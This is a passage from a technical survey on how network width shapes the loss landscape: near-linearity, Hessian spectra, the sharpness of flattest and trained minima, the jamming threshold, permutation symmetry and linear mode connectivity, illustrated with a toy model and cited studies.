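The data can still matter before training. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) studies inputs drawn from several clusters and a model whose weights all start at zero. An outlier rises above the bulk only if the clusters' signal is stronger than a critical value. The data therefore don't always determine the outliers, although they did when Sagun and colleagues added classes.

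### Why a wide network becomes nearly linear

The Fisher matrix leaves out the residual part R of the Hessian. R is built from ∇²f, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output. In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) proved that in NTP the norm of ∇²f (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) shrinks like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, while the length of the gradient ∇f stays about the same.

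A network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights vᵢ of 1 or −1 shows why:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢx).

Each trainable weight wᵢ affects only its own hidden unit, so ∇²f is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√N. Its norm is the largest of these entries in absolute value, which is of order 1/√N. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of N terms of order 1/N, so it is of order 1. Liu and colleagues extend the result to deep, convolutional and residual networks with smooth nonlinearities and a linear output layer, where N is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

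The bound holds within any fixed distance of the starting weights, which matters because the distance covered in training does not shrink with width. To change the output by 1, the weights must move at least 1 divided by the largest gradient length along the way. Each weight may move by only about 1/√N, but N such movements add up to a distance of order 1. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that wide networks are nearly linear because the second derivative shrinks, not because individual weights move little. The small second derivative keeps the gradient, and with it the NTK, almost constant over the whole distance.

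We can check this in the toy model f = s Σᵢ aᵢbᵢx with x = 1. The only nonzero second derivatives are with respect to a pair aᵢ and bᵢ, and each equals s. The matrix ∇²f therefore has N eigenvalues of s and N of −s, so its norm is exactly s for any weights. If the output has to change by about 1, we should compare this norm with the squared length of the gradient.

| Toy model at a typical start | Norm of ∇²f | Squared gradient | Ratio |
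|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1 | N + 1 | 1/(N + 1) |
| NTP | 1/√N | 2 | 1/(2√N) |
| μP | 1/N | 2/N | ½ |

At a width of 10,000, the ratio of the second derivative to the squared gradient is 0.005 in NTP, and the network is close to linear. In μP, the second derivative is even smaller, but the squared gradient shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio stays at ½ and the network does not become linear however wide it is.

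There is also an exception within NTP. If the network applies a nonlinear function φ to its output, the second derivative becomes

∇²φ(f) = φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ + φ′(f)∇²f.

The last term still vanishes as N grows, but the first does not, because the gradient keeps its length. The NTK of the new output therefore changes during training even in an infinitely wide network. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on a small artificial dataset with networks of 30 to one million hidden units. With a linear output, the kernel changed less and less as width increased. When they added a softmax, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities, the kernel changed substantially at every width. So a wide classifier's raw outputs can be nearly linear in the weights even though its predicted probabilities are not.

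A single narrow hidden layer also prevents the network from becoming linear. In a network whose other two hidden layers had 10,000 units, the change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

### How the spectrum evolves

In the toy model, R also adds many small positive and negative curvatures to the loss surface before training. R is the residual r times ∇²f, so in NTP it has N eigenvalues of r/√N and N of −r/√N. For N = 10,000 and r = 1, G contributes one eigenvalue of 2, while R contributes 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 and 10,000 of −0.01. The loss surface thus curves slightly downwards along about half of the directions in the bulk. Widening the network shrinks each of these eigenvalues, but the sum of their squares is 2r² at every width.

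Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*, proved that deep networks in NTP behave similarly. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the largest eigenvalue of R vanishes while the sum of its squared eigenvalues stays finite. In directions where either G or R has substantial curvature, the other has almost none, so the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are approximately those of G together with those of R. This agrees with Papyan's (2019) measurements in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, where G accounts for the outliers and R for most of the energy in the bulk.

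This separation makes the later spectrum predictable. For the squared loss, the spectrum of G stays fixed throughout training in the infinite-width limit, because the NTK does. For cross-entropy, it still changes as the predictions become more confident. As R fades, the surface becomes steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. Jacot and colleagues checked the theory on 256 small images of digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units. Averaged over 250 runs, the sums of powers of the eigenvalues closely matched the predictions.

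Both the separation and the fixed spectrum depend on the NTP scaling. Jacot and colleagues also considered the mean-field limit, which divides the output by a further √N and multiplies the learning rate by N, as μP does in the toy model. With the learning rate included, G is the same as in NTP, but R is √N times larger. They could describe this limit only at initialisation because its NTK changes during training.

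In the toy model under μP, the output starts near zero, so for a target of 1 the residual is about −1. Multiplying the Hessian by N to account for the learning rate gives a largest eigenvalue of about 2.4, whereas G alone gives 2. Nearly all the other eigenvalues are 1 or −1, in equal numbers, so the starting point is a strongly curved saddle with no bulk of near-zero eigenvalues. Deeper networks do have this bulk, because for a fixed dataset the number of nonzero eigenvalues of R grows at most in proportion to N, while the number of weights grows as N².

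## How flat is the flattest minimum, and does width change it?

A network that can fit its training data exactly can usually do so with many different settings of its weights, and some of these minima are much flatter than others. The flatness of the flattest minimum depends only on the loss surface, while the flatness of the one that training finds also depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. In the toy model under NTP, the flattest minimum gets flatter as the network widens, but the sharpness of the minimum that training finds stays at about 2.

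### A lower bound in the toy model

At a perfect fit, the toy model f(x) = s Σ aᵢbᵢx has a sharpness of S = s² Σ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²). For any two numbers, a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|, so

S ≥ 2s² Σ |aᵢbᵢ| ≥ 2s² |Σ aᵢbᵢ| = 2s|y|.

The last step holds because s Σ aᵢbᵢ = y at a perfect fit. The fits that reach the bound are those where |aᵢ| = |bᵢ| in every hidden unit and all the products aᵢbᵢ have the same sign as y.

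For y = 1, the table compares the sharpness at this minimum with the sharpness after training from a typical start with very small steps. The last row gives the scaled sharpness in μP.

| | Flattest fit, N = 100 | Flattest fit, N = 10,000 | Fit after training, N = 100 | Fit after training, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2 | 2 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| NTP | 0.2 | 0.02 | about 2 | about 2 |
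| μP | 0.02 | 0.0002 | about 0.028 | about 0.00028 |
| μP, scaled | 2 | 2 | about 2.8 | about 2.8 |

The minimum sharpness in SP stays at 2 as width grows. A wide network contains every narrower one, including the network with one hidden unit and a = b = 1, which fits the target with a sharpness of 2. Extra units whose weights are all zero add no curvature, and the bound shows that using them can't make the fit any flatter.

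In NTP, the flattest fits are far from where training starts. With 10,000 hidden units, one of them has every weight equal to 0.1, while the initial weights have a typical size of 1. The weight vector has a norm of about 141 at the start and 14 at any of the flattest fits, so training would have to move it a distance of at least 127 to reach one. There is usually a perfect fit at a distance of only about 1 from the start. In μP, setting every weight to 1 gives one of the flattest fits, so the weights only need to align with each other, not shrink.

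In NTP, gradient descent with very small steps can't get from a typical start to a flattest fit, however long it runs. It conserves C = (Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²)² − 4(Σaᵢbᵢ)², which is about 4N² at a typical start and zero at every flattest fit.

*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) uses the same bound to define a "forbidden region" that training can never enter. In this version, the current output replaces y, so the bound applies to the NTK at every point of the surface. The bound also gives a critical learning rate, 1/(s|y|), above which no perfect fit is stable. In NTP this rate grows as √N and reaches 100 at a width of 10,000 for y = 1. But training from a typical start fails at much lower rates. For a target of zero, Kalra and colleagues put the limit at 4 divided by the initial NTK, which is about 2 in NTP. The sharpness of the flattest minimum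 is therefore a poor guide to which learning rates are usable in a wide NTP network.

The bound extends to any number of training examples with a single input feature. Singh and Hofmann's *Closed form of the Hessian Spectrum for some Neural Networks* gives all the Hessian eigenvalues of the toy model with s = 1, at any width. At the best fit, even if some error remains, the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue. It equals the mean squared input times Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²), so its smallest possible value is twice the mean squared input times the absolute slope of the fitted line. In a ReLU network of the same form, positive and negative inputs activate different hidden units, so the Hessian splits into two blocks that each behave like the linear case.

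### Deep linear networks

Stacking more linear layers leaves the network's function linear but changes its loss surface. Let d be the depth, meaning the number of weight matrices. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, found the sharpness of the flattest minimum when the data are white, which means that the input features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. For the squared loss with its factor of ½, averaged over the examples, it is

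S_min = d σ^(2 − 2/d).

Here σ is the largest singular value of the best-fitting linear map, which is the largest factor by which the map can stretch an input. (Several papers in this section leave out the ½, which doubles their values.) The formula does not depend on width, as long as every hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers, which lets the network represent every linear map.

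The factor d is easiest to see in a chain with one unit per layer, whose output for x = 1 is the product of its d weights. When this product equals the target y, the sharpness is y² Σ 1/wⱼ², which is smallest when all the weights have the same absolute value. For y = 1, each weight is then 1 or −1 and adds 1 to the sharpness, so the minimum sharpness is 2 for a two-layer chain and 10 for a ten-layer chain.

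Depth can also make the flattest minimum flatter if the target is small. For σ = 0.01, the formula gives a sharpness of 0.02 at two layers, 0.0025 at nine and 0.006 at fifty. Sharpness is lowest at a depth of 2 ln(1/σ), or about nine layers. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports a similar dependence in a linear network with one unit per hidden layer and weights of equal size in every layer. There, greater depth raises the sharpness if a measure of the dataset's difficulty is above 1 and lowers it if the measure is below 1. This decrease can't continue indefinitely, because the paper's lower bound on sharpness eventually grows in proportion to depth.

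Real data are rarely white. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, drop this assumption for networks with a single output. Let w be the smallest set of coefficients that gives the best linear fit, c the mean squared input along the direction of w, and Λ the largest mean squared input along any direction. They prove that

d c ‖w‖^(2 − 2/d) ≤ S_min ≤ ‖w‖^(2 − 2/d) √((2d − 1)Λ² + (d − 1)²c²).

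Neither side depends on width, and the theorem needs no condition on it, because even a network with one unit per layer can represent any linear map to a single output. For white data, c = Λ = 1 and both sides match Mulayoff and Michaeli's formula. If Λ = 10 and c = 1, a ten-layer network with ‖w‖ = 1 has a minimum sharpness between 10 and 44.5.

These results are for networks without multipliers, as in SP. Marion and Chizat also allow a fixed factor p on the output, which multiplies both bounds by p^(2/d). With two layers and p = s, this recovers the bound 2s|y|. We can use the same factor to find the effect of width in deeper networks by combining all the multipliers into p:

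- In NTP, the d − 1 multipliers of 1/√N make the minimum sharpness fall as N^(−(1 − 1/d)). Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 lowers it tenfold in a two-layer network and about 63-fold in a ten-layer one.
- In μP, the last multiplier is 1/N, so the minimum sharpness falls as 1/N at every depth. The scaled minimum therefore does not depend on width.

### Minima that are not the flattest

Mulayoff and Michaeli thought that a formula for the sharpness of an arbitrary minimum of a deep linear network was out of reach. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived one. They study the problem of writing a target matrix M as a product of d matrices, which is equivalent to training a linear network on white data. Width again enters only through the condition that the hidden layers be wide enough for an exact fit. With two layers A and B, the sharpness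 at any perfect fit is

S = σ(A)² + σ(B)²,

where σ(·) is the largest singular value. The fit is one of the flattest exactly when both singular values equal √σ(M).

Although N does not appear in this formula, width can affect the sharpness of a particular minimum. If A has a fixed number of rows and N columns of random entries of fixed size, σ(A) grows as √N. A minimum whose weights still look random can therefore get sharper with width while the flattest minimum stays the same. This happens in the toy model under SP.

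The formula also shows that the flattest minima need not be balanced across layers. Kamber and Parhi consider a diagonal target with entries 11, 2 and 1. One exact factorization uses diagonal matrices with entries (√11, 2/3, 1) and (√11, 3, 1). Its sharpness is 22, the lowest possible, even though it splits the 2 very unevenly between the layers. The largest eigenvalue depends only on the strongest direction, so the weaker ones can be unbalanced without affecting it. This imbalance would increase a measure based on the trace, so a fit with the smallest possible largest eigenvalue need not have the smallest trace.

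To check that the formula predicts stability, Kamber and Parhi used three layers with a hidden width of 20 to factorize a random 10 × 20 matrix. They started gradient descent within 10⁻¹² of a minimum, displaced along the steepest direction. Gradient descent converged when the learning rate was at most 2 divided by the predicted sharpness and moved away from the minimum at higher rates.

### How the labels set the minimum

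For a classifier trained with the squared loss, the size of the target map has a simple interpretation. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, analyse linear networks of any width and depth under two assumptions. The inputs vary equally in every direction, and consecutive layers are balanced, which means that they share their nonzero singular values and line up with each other. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 in each direction and the network fits every label, the sharpness is

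S = d α^(1 − 1/d),

where α is the fraction of training examples in the largest class. This is Mulayoff and Michaeli's minimum with σ² = α. For a two-layer network and ten equally common classes, it gives 0.63. If one class makes up half the data, the value rises to 1.41. With four layers, the values are 0.71 and 2.38.

This formula does not depend on width either, provided the network can represent the best linear fit. Width affects only how many directions can be curved. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the square of the narrowest layer's width, counting the input and output layers. A classifier with ten outputs therefore has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however wide its hidden layers are.

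Singh and colleagues also prove bounds on the sharpness for balanced layers and uneven inputs. The lower bound is the mean squared input along the strongest direction times σ(W)^(2(d − 1)), where σ(W) is the largest singular value of each layer and d is the depth. The upper bound is d times the lower bound. On standard image datasets, whose inputs are very uneven, the sharpness was close to the lower bound, so the factor d in the formula for white data may overstate the effect of depth on real data.

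### When does training find a flat minimum?

Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that if the data are white, the input and output have the same size, and every layer is a square matrix that starts as the identity, gradient descent with vanishingly small steps can converge only to a flattest minimum. This initialization resembles that of a residual network in which each layer adds a correction to its input and all the corrections start at zero.

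Marion and Chizat prove a weaker guarantee for random starts. It assumes that the initial weights are small enough, the data determine a unique best fit, and ‖w‖ is at least 1. The final sharpness is then at most 4Λ/λ times the minimum, where λ is the smallest mean squared input along any direction. For white data, this factor is 4 at any width or depth. They prove a similar bound for residual networks that start near the identity, with a constant that depends on the size of the initial noise but not on width or depth.

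The first guarantee does not cover the toy model under SP, because the model's initial weights are far too large for the theorem. The model can therefore end about 5,000 times as sharp as its flattest minimum, as it does at a width of 10,000, without contradicting the guarantee. The guaranteed ratio does not depend on width, but the proof limits the total size of each layer's initial weights, so the allowed size of each weight shrinks as the network widens. For ten layers of 100 units, the initial weights would need a standard deviation below about 0.00002, whereas SP uses 0.1 in the hidden layers.

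Weight decay can remove the dependence on the starting point. In the toy model, S is s² times the squared length of the weights, so a small penalty on that length selects the flattest of the perfect fits. In *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) show that with weight decay, all the global minima of a chain with one unit per layer have the same Hessian eigenvalues, except at two special target values. For matrices, they prove that each layer has the same total size at every global minimum, for almost all targets. They also give a lower bound on the trace but leave open whether any minimum reaches it.

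If the penalty on the weights is too strong, the penalized loss is lowest when the output is zero. In the toy model, with a penalty of ½β times the squared length of the weights, this happens when β ≥ s|y|. For y = 1, the threshold in NTP falls from 0.1 at a width of 100 to 0.01 at a width of 10,000. In SP it is 1 at every width.

### The sharpness that SGD selects

Noise in SGD can also move the weights from one minimum to another. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies a deep linear network trained on labels that come from a linear rule plus random noise. It uses an approximation from earlier work in which SGD with a small learning rate η behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of its minibatch gradients. Under this approximation, SGD tends toward the minima where these gradients fluctuate least.

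In this approximation, every minimum that SGD selects has the same Hessian eigenvalues, whatever the starting weights. Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the Hessian's trace and derive an exact formula for it in terms of the inputs, the linear rule, the label noise and the depth. Width appears only in the condition that every layer be wide enough to represent the rule. In a narrower network, SGD learns only the rule's strongest components, and the result is similar.

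SGD selects the flattest minimum only if the label noise is equally strong and independent across the outputs. The fluctuation weights each output's squared gradient by the variance of its noise, while the trace weights all outputs equally. If one output is much noisier than another, SGD reduces the sensitivity of the noisy output and leaves the curvature high for the quieter one. For a three-layer network with two inputs and two outputs, and noise with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the paper's formula gives a trace of about 258, compared with 12 at the flattest minimum. The sharpness and its minimum both grow roughly in proportion to depth, so their ratio depends little on depth.

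In experiments with linear networks, SGD approached the predicted minimum when the noise was equal and reached sharper solutions when it was unequal. When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpness stopped rising. This supports their explanation, because the extra term vanishes at a minimum when every step uses the whole dataset.

The theory describes where SGD ends up but not how long it takes, which can depend heavily on width. The toy model has only one output, so with noisy labels SGD should eventually reach the flattest minimum. Each step multiplies C by exactly (1 − η²s²r²)², where r is the residual on that step's noisy label. In NTP s² = 1/N, so C shrinks more slowly in wider networks. With a learning rate of 0.1, label noise of 0.1 and y = 1, getting within about 40% of the minimum sharpness takes roughly 2 million steps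 at width 100 and 460 million at width 10,000. In μP the product ηs does not depend on width, so C shrinks at the same rate at every width. Training may therefore end long before a wide NTP network reaches the sharpness the theory predicts.

### Do the results hold in nonlinear networks?

Part of the argument about width carries over exactly to networks whose nonlinearity gives zero for a zero input, as tanh does. We can add hidden units with all their weights at zero without changing the function or the sharpness at a perfect fit, so widening such a network in SP can never raise its minimum sharpness.

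However, the lower bound can fail with a tanh activation. When a network with a single tanh unit has a large hidden weight, its output is very close to the output weight a and barely changes with the hidden weight. With a ≈ 100, it fits a target of 100 with a sharpness of about 1, whereas a linear network with s = 1 would have a sharpness of at least 200.

The linear bounds can still be a useful guide when the target is simple. Marion and Chizat trained networks with GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, on data from a linear rule. With no label noise and small initial weights, the final sharpness was close to the linear bounds. With noisy labels, the sharpness rose to 2/η at every learning rate and initial scale they tried. They suspect that the networks fitted the noise, which requires a more complicated function than the linear rule.

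The effect of class proportions depended more on the inputs than on the nonlinearity. When Singh and colleagues replaced evenly spread inputs with raw ones, the relation between sharpness and the largest class no longer held, even in a linear network. The relation did hold when they instead used a standard initialization with unbalanced layers, and a tanh network initialized this way showed a qualitatively similar trend.

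Xu and colleagues found that more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and small transformers, with both squared and cross-entropy losses. The increase in sharpness levelled off when the noise was very uneven, which they attribute to limited training time. These experiments varied the noise at fixed widths, so they support the claim that the data affects sharpness but do not test whether the selected sharpness is independent of width in nonlinear networks.

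## Does width change how many minima there are and how they connect?

A network that is too narrow cannot fit its training data perfectly. Once it is wide enough, the perfect fits usually form continuous surfaces in weight space instead of isolated points. With still more width, separate surfaces can join, so the weights can move from one perfect fit to another without raising the loss.

### The width at which training first fits the data

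In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest network that could be trained to fit a given dataset. They started with a network large enough to fit every example, then narrowed it at fixed depth until training could no longer fit them all. They mainly used a hinge loss, which is zero for an example when the output is correct by at least a set margin. An example that falls short of the margin is "unsatisfied".

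For random inputs with random labels, the threshold was sharp. ReLU networks with about 8,000 parameters fitted all the data when there were fewer than about 2.8 examples per parameter. Above 2.9, the loss stayed positive, and the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about 0.75 per parameter. A network with 40 inputs and five hidden layers of 40 units is about this size, so it could fit roughly 22,000 random examples, but with slightly more data, about 6,000 would be unsatisfied. Geiger and colleagues compare this to jamming, in which loose grains become rigid when packed too densely.

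The threshold depended on the number of parameters and hardly at all on depth. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so the threshold width for random data grows only as the square root of the number of examples. Four times as many examples need a network about twice as wide. Networks needed far fewer parameters to classify handwritten digits as even or odd than to fit random data, and the number grew more slowly as examples were added.

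The Gauss-Newton decomposition H = G + R suggests why training above the threshold does not get stuck at a positive loss. Under the hinge loss, only unsatisfied examples contribute to G, and each adds at most one curved direction. R curves downwards in a fraction c of all P directions, where c is about 0.5 for ReLU networks and 0.43 for the tanh networks that Geiger and colleagues measured. At a minimum with positive loss, G has to cancel this downward curvature, which takes at least cP unsatisfied examples. With n training examples, no such minimum can exist once P exceeds n/c, or about 2.3n for tanh. ReLU networks have kinks in their loss surface that can also hold the weights in place, which raises the bound to about 4n. In the experiments, far fewer parameters than these bounds were enough to avoid getting stuck.

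This argument is not a proof, because it assumes that c does not shrink as the network grows and that nearly all the weights affect the output. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) notes that a badly initialised network can give the same output for every input. Such a network can easily get stuck, however many parameters it has.

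### Why perfect fits form surfaces

Under the squared loss, fitting one output exactly imposes one equation on the P weights, and each independent equation removes one dimension from the set of solutions. This is why the perfect fits of the two-weight network form curves. With n examples and C outputs per example, we should expect the solutions to form a surface of dimension P − Cn.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks with one output. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends the result to several outputs. The extension applies to smooth nonlinearities and may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. The theorem does not rule out an empty surface, but a perfect fit is guaranteed to exist if the last hidden layer has more than n units. According to the paper, perfect fits probably appear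 at much smaller widths, which agrees with the jamming experiments.

For the width-200 classifier, the formula gives a surface of about 606,000 dimensions, which accounts for the flat directions of its Hessian at a perfect fit. In the toy model with one example, the surface has 2N − 1 dimensions at width N, or 199 at width 100 and 19,999 at width 10,000.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) links such high-dimensional minima to the many weight settings that give the same output. Exact symmetries explain only a small part of the dimension here. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights adds one dimension per hidden unit, or 400 for a ReLU network of this size. Moving in most of the other directions changes what the network computes on new inputs but not on the training examples.

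The hinge loss behaves differently because each example only has to clear the margin. Above the threshold, the perfect fits therefore fill a P-dimensional region. At the threshold, about 0.75P constraints are only just met, which leaves a surface with about 0.25P dimensions.

### Swapping hidden units

If we swap two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Because of this permutation symmetry, a layer of N different units has N! equivalent orderings, which is about 3.6 million for 10 units.

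Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that widening a network can connect these copies. Suppose a network with one hidden layer needs at least N₀ units for a perfect fit, and this fit is unique apart from the order of the units. At width N₀ there are N₀! separate minima, and adding one unit connects them all.

The smallest case has N₀ = 1. Let the target be 3σ(2x), where σ is a smooth nonlinearity, so that one unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 fits it. With two units, the output is a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), and there are three lines of perfect fits:

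- Unit 1 does all the work (w₁ = 2, a₁ = 3). Unit 2 has a₂ = 0, so w₂ can take any value.
- Both units have an incoming weight of 2 and share the output, with a₁ + a₂ = 3.
- Unit 2 does all the work (w₂ = 2, a₂ = 3). Unit 1 has a₁ = 0, so w₁ can take any value.

The first line meets the second where w₂ = 2 and a₂ = 0, and the second meets the third where a₁ = 0. We can therefore replace unit 1 with unit 2 at zero loss, by first moving w₂ to 2 and then shifting the outgoing weight from a₁ to a₂. In a larger network, the spare unit lets the other units change places one at a time until they reach any order. There are 12 such flat sets for N₀ = 2 and N = 3, and 60 for N₀ = 3 and N = 4. The same construction works for deep networks with one extra unit in every hidden layer.

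Widening also copies critical points, the places where the gradient is zero, from narrower networks. Take a critical point of a network with r units, duplicate some of the units and split each one's outgoing weights among its copies. The gradient is still zero. The number of flat sets that this creates at width N is the number of ways to assign N units to r originals so that each original is used at least once:

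G(r, N) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) (r choose i) iᴺ, with i running from 1 to r.

When r is less than N₀, the loss at these points is positive, so they can slow or stop training. If the original point is a saddle with a direction of negative curvature, all its copies are saddles too.

The formulas of Şimşek and colleagues give these counts for N₀ = 10, if we assume one distinct critical point at each width from 1 to 9.

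| Width N | Flat sets of perfect fits | Inherited critical sets for each set of perfect fits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 240 million | 5.8 |
| 12 | 9.1 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 259 billion | 0.94 |

Both numbers grow very quickly, but the perfect fits outnumber the inherited critical points after only three extra units. At a width of 100, sets of perfect fits outnumber inherited sets by more than 30,000 to one. For tasks that need more units, it takes more extra units before the perfect fits outnumber the inherited points. With N₀ = 100 and one extra unit, a single critical point of the 99-unit network produces 24 times as many sets as there are sets of perfect fits.

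These counts don't measure how likely training is to reach either kind of set, and the loss may have other critical points that don't come from narrower networks. In a small experiment, though, training became more reliable with width, as the counts suggest. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a four-unit network and trained wider networks on it from 50 random starts. Only a fraction of the runs found a perfect fit at width 5, but they did so consistently at width 45.

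### How much width guarantees connection?

The result for one extra unit assumes that the smallest perfect fit is essentially unique, which may not hold for a finite dataset. Other theorems drop that assumption but usually need much more width. Many of them concern sublevel sets, each of which contains all the weights whose loss is at or below a given value. If every sublevel set is connected, all global minima lie in a single valley, and no separate valley ends at a higher loss.

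An early result in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2017) shows that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the barrier between two solutions vanishes as the width goes to infinity. *Neural Networks with Finite Intrinsic Dimension Have No Spurious Valleys* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) shows that a network with one hidden layer has no valleys that end above the lowest loss if it has at least as many units as there are independent functions that a single unit can produce. On n training examples this number is at most n, so n units are enough. There can still be several separate valleys that all reach the lowest loss.

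*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved that every sublevel set of a deep network is connected if the first hidden layer has 2n units, where n is the number of training examples, and the later layers never get wider. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the required first-layer width to n + 1. This is close to the best possible, because a network with one hidden layer of n units can have disconnected sublevel sets. For 22,000 examples, the theorem needs a first layer of 22,001 units, but the random-data experiments suggest that five layers of 40 units are enough to fit them perfectly. The theorem does not show whether the minima connect at widths between these two.

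*Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi et al., 2019) replaced the minimum width with a condition on the trained networks. If half the units in each of two ReLU networks can be removed without much increase in loss, a path made of a few straight segments connects the networks at low loss. With one hidden layer, the path first shifts network A's computation onto half its units, leaving the others with outgoing weights of zero. It then gives these idle units the incoming weights of network B, reduced in the same way, which doesn't change the output. Finally, it scales A's outgoing weights down to zero while scaling B's up from zero. During this last step, the output moves in a straight line from reduced A's to reduced B's, so the squared or cross-entropy loss never exceeds that of the worse reduced network.

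Wide networks often have enough spare units for this, but extra width alone does not guarantee it. Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a ReLU network with more units than it needs still has disconnected global minima. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020) showed that, for solutions found by SGD, the barrier along such paths vanishes as width increases.

### Straight lines between trained networks

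Linear mode connectivity is a stronger property, because the path must be a single straight line. The loss barrier between two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B is the largest value of

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

for λ between 0 and 1. Two networks are linearly connected if this is nearly zero.

Permutation symmetry can create a barrier between two copies of the same solution. In the two-unit example, let σ be ReLU and let the target at x = 1 be 6. In network A, unit 1 produces the entire output and unit 2's weights are all zero. In network B, the units are swapped. Halfway between the two networks, both units have incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 1.5. The output is 3 instead of 6, so the barrier under the squared loss is 4.5. If we first swap the units of B, the networks become identical and the barrier disappears.

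Entezari and colleagues (2022) conjectured that, for two sufficiently wide networks trained with SGD, some reordering of one network's units almost always removes the barrier between them. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) tested this with an algorithm that searches for the ordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. It worked for wide networks but not for those of ordinary width. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, it needed 32 times the usual width for a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) and four times for the convolutional network VGG-16. A common explanation was that wider networks offer more orderings to choose from.

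Ito and colleagues tested whether width could remove the barrier without reordering. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 units on handwritten digits (MNIST) and images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the convolutional networks VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They also trained narrower and wider versions, up to 16 times the standard width, or 32 times for ResNet-20. For each setting, they averaged the weights of pairs of independently trained networks. The averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width and approached that of the originals.

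The table gives the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint for the widest networks, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three pairs. It also gives the barrier in test loss without reordering.

| Network and data | Width | Accuracy drop, no reordering | Accuracy drop, units matched | Loss barrier, no reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.013 |
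| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 0.056 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 | 0.087 |

The table shows little evidence that matching helps at these widths, though three pairs are too few to conclude that it makes things worse. Even randomly shuffling both networks' units did not harm the averaged network when it was wide enough. A shortage of permutations therefore cannot be the only reason narrower networks have barriers.

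The loss barriers in the table depend on a correction to the averaged network's outputs. This network usually chooses the right class but gives it too low a probability, so its cross-entropy loss stays well above that of the original networks. Ito and colleagues rescaled its outputs by a single factor, chosen on 20% of the test set, and measured the loss on the other 80%. Without rescaling, the loss along the line still rises even in very wide networks, so they found linear connectivity in accuracy and in the corrected loss, but not in the original loss.

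They explain the loss of confidence by a pattern in the hidden layers. In a wide network, layer ℓ of the averaged network has an output close to

(½)^ℓ × (output of A + output of B).

The two-unit example follows this rule exactly, because each network uses a unit that the other leaves idle. These networks have two layers of weights, so the averaged network outputs a quarter of 6 + 6, which is 3, half the correct answer. In the fully connected networks, which have four layers of weights, the rule predicts outputs one eighth as large as the average of the two networks' outputs. The predicted class is then the same as if we had averaged the two networks' outputs directly. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20, batch normalisation offsets much of the shrinkage.

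The rule holds under two conditions. First, applying ReLU to the sum of the two networks' signals must give the same result as applying it to each signal and then adding. Second, the weights of one network must produce almost no output when applied to the hidden activations of the other. Ito and colleagues found that both conditions held more closely as width increased. Most hidden units in the widest networks were nearly inactive, and the active units of the two networks overlapped less. The two networks therefore don't need similar weights, because the averaged network can hold both solutions in largely different units, much as the construction for one hidden layer uses spare units.

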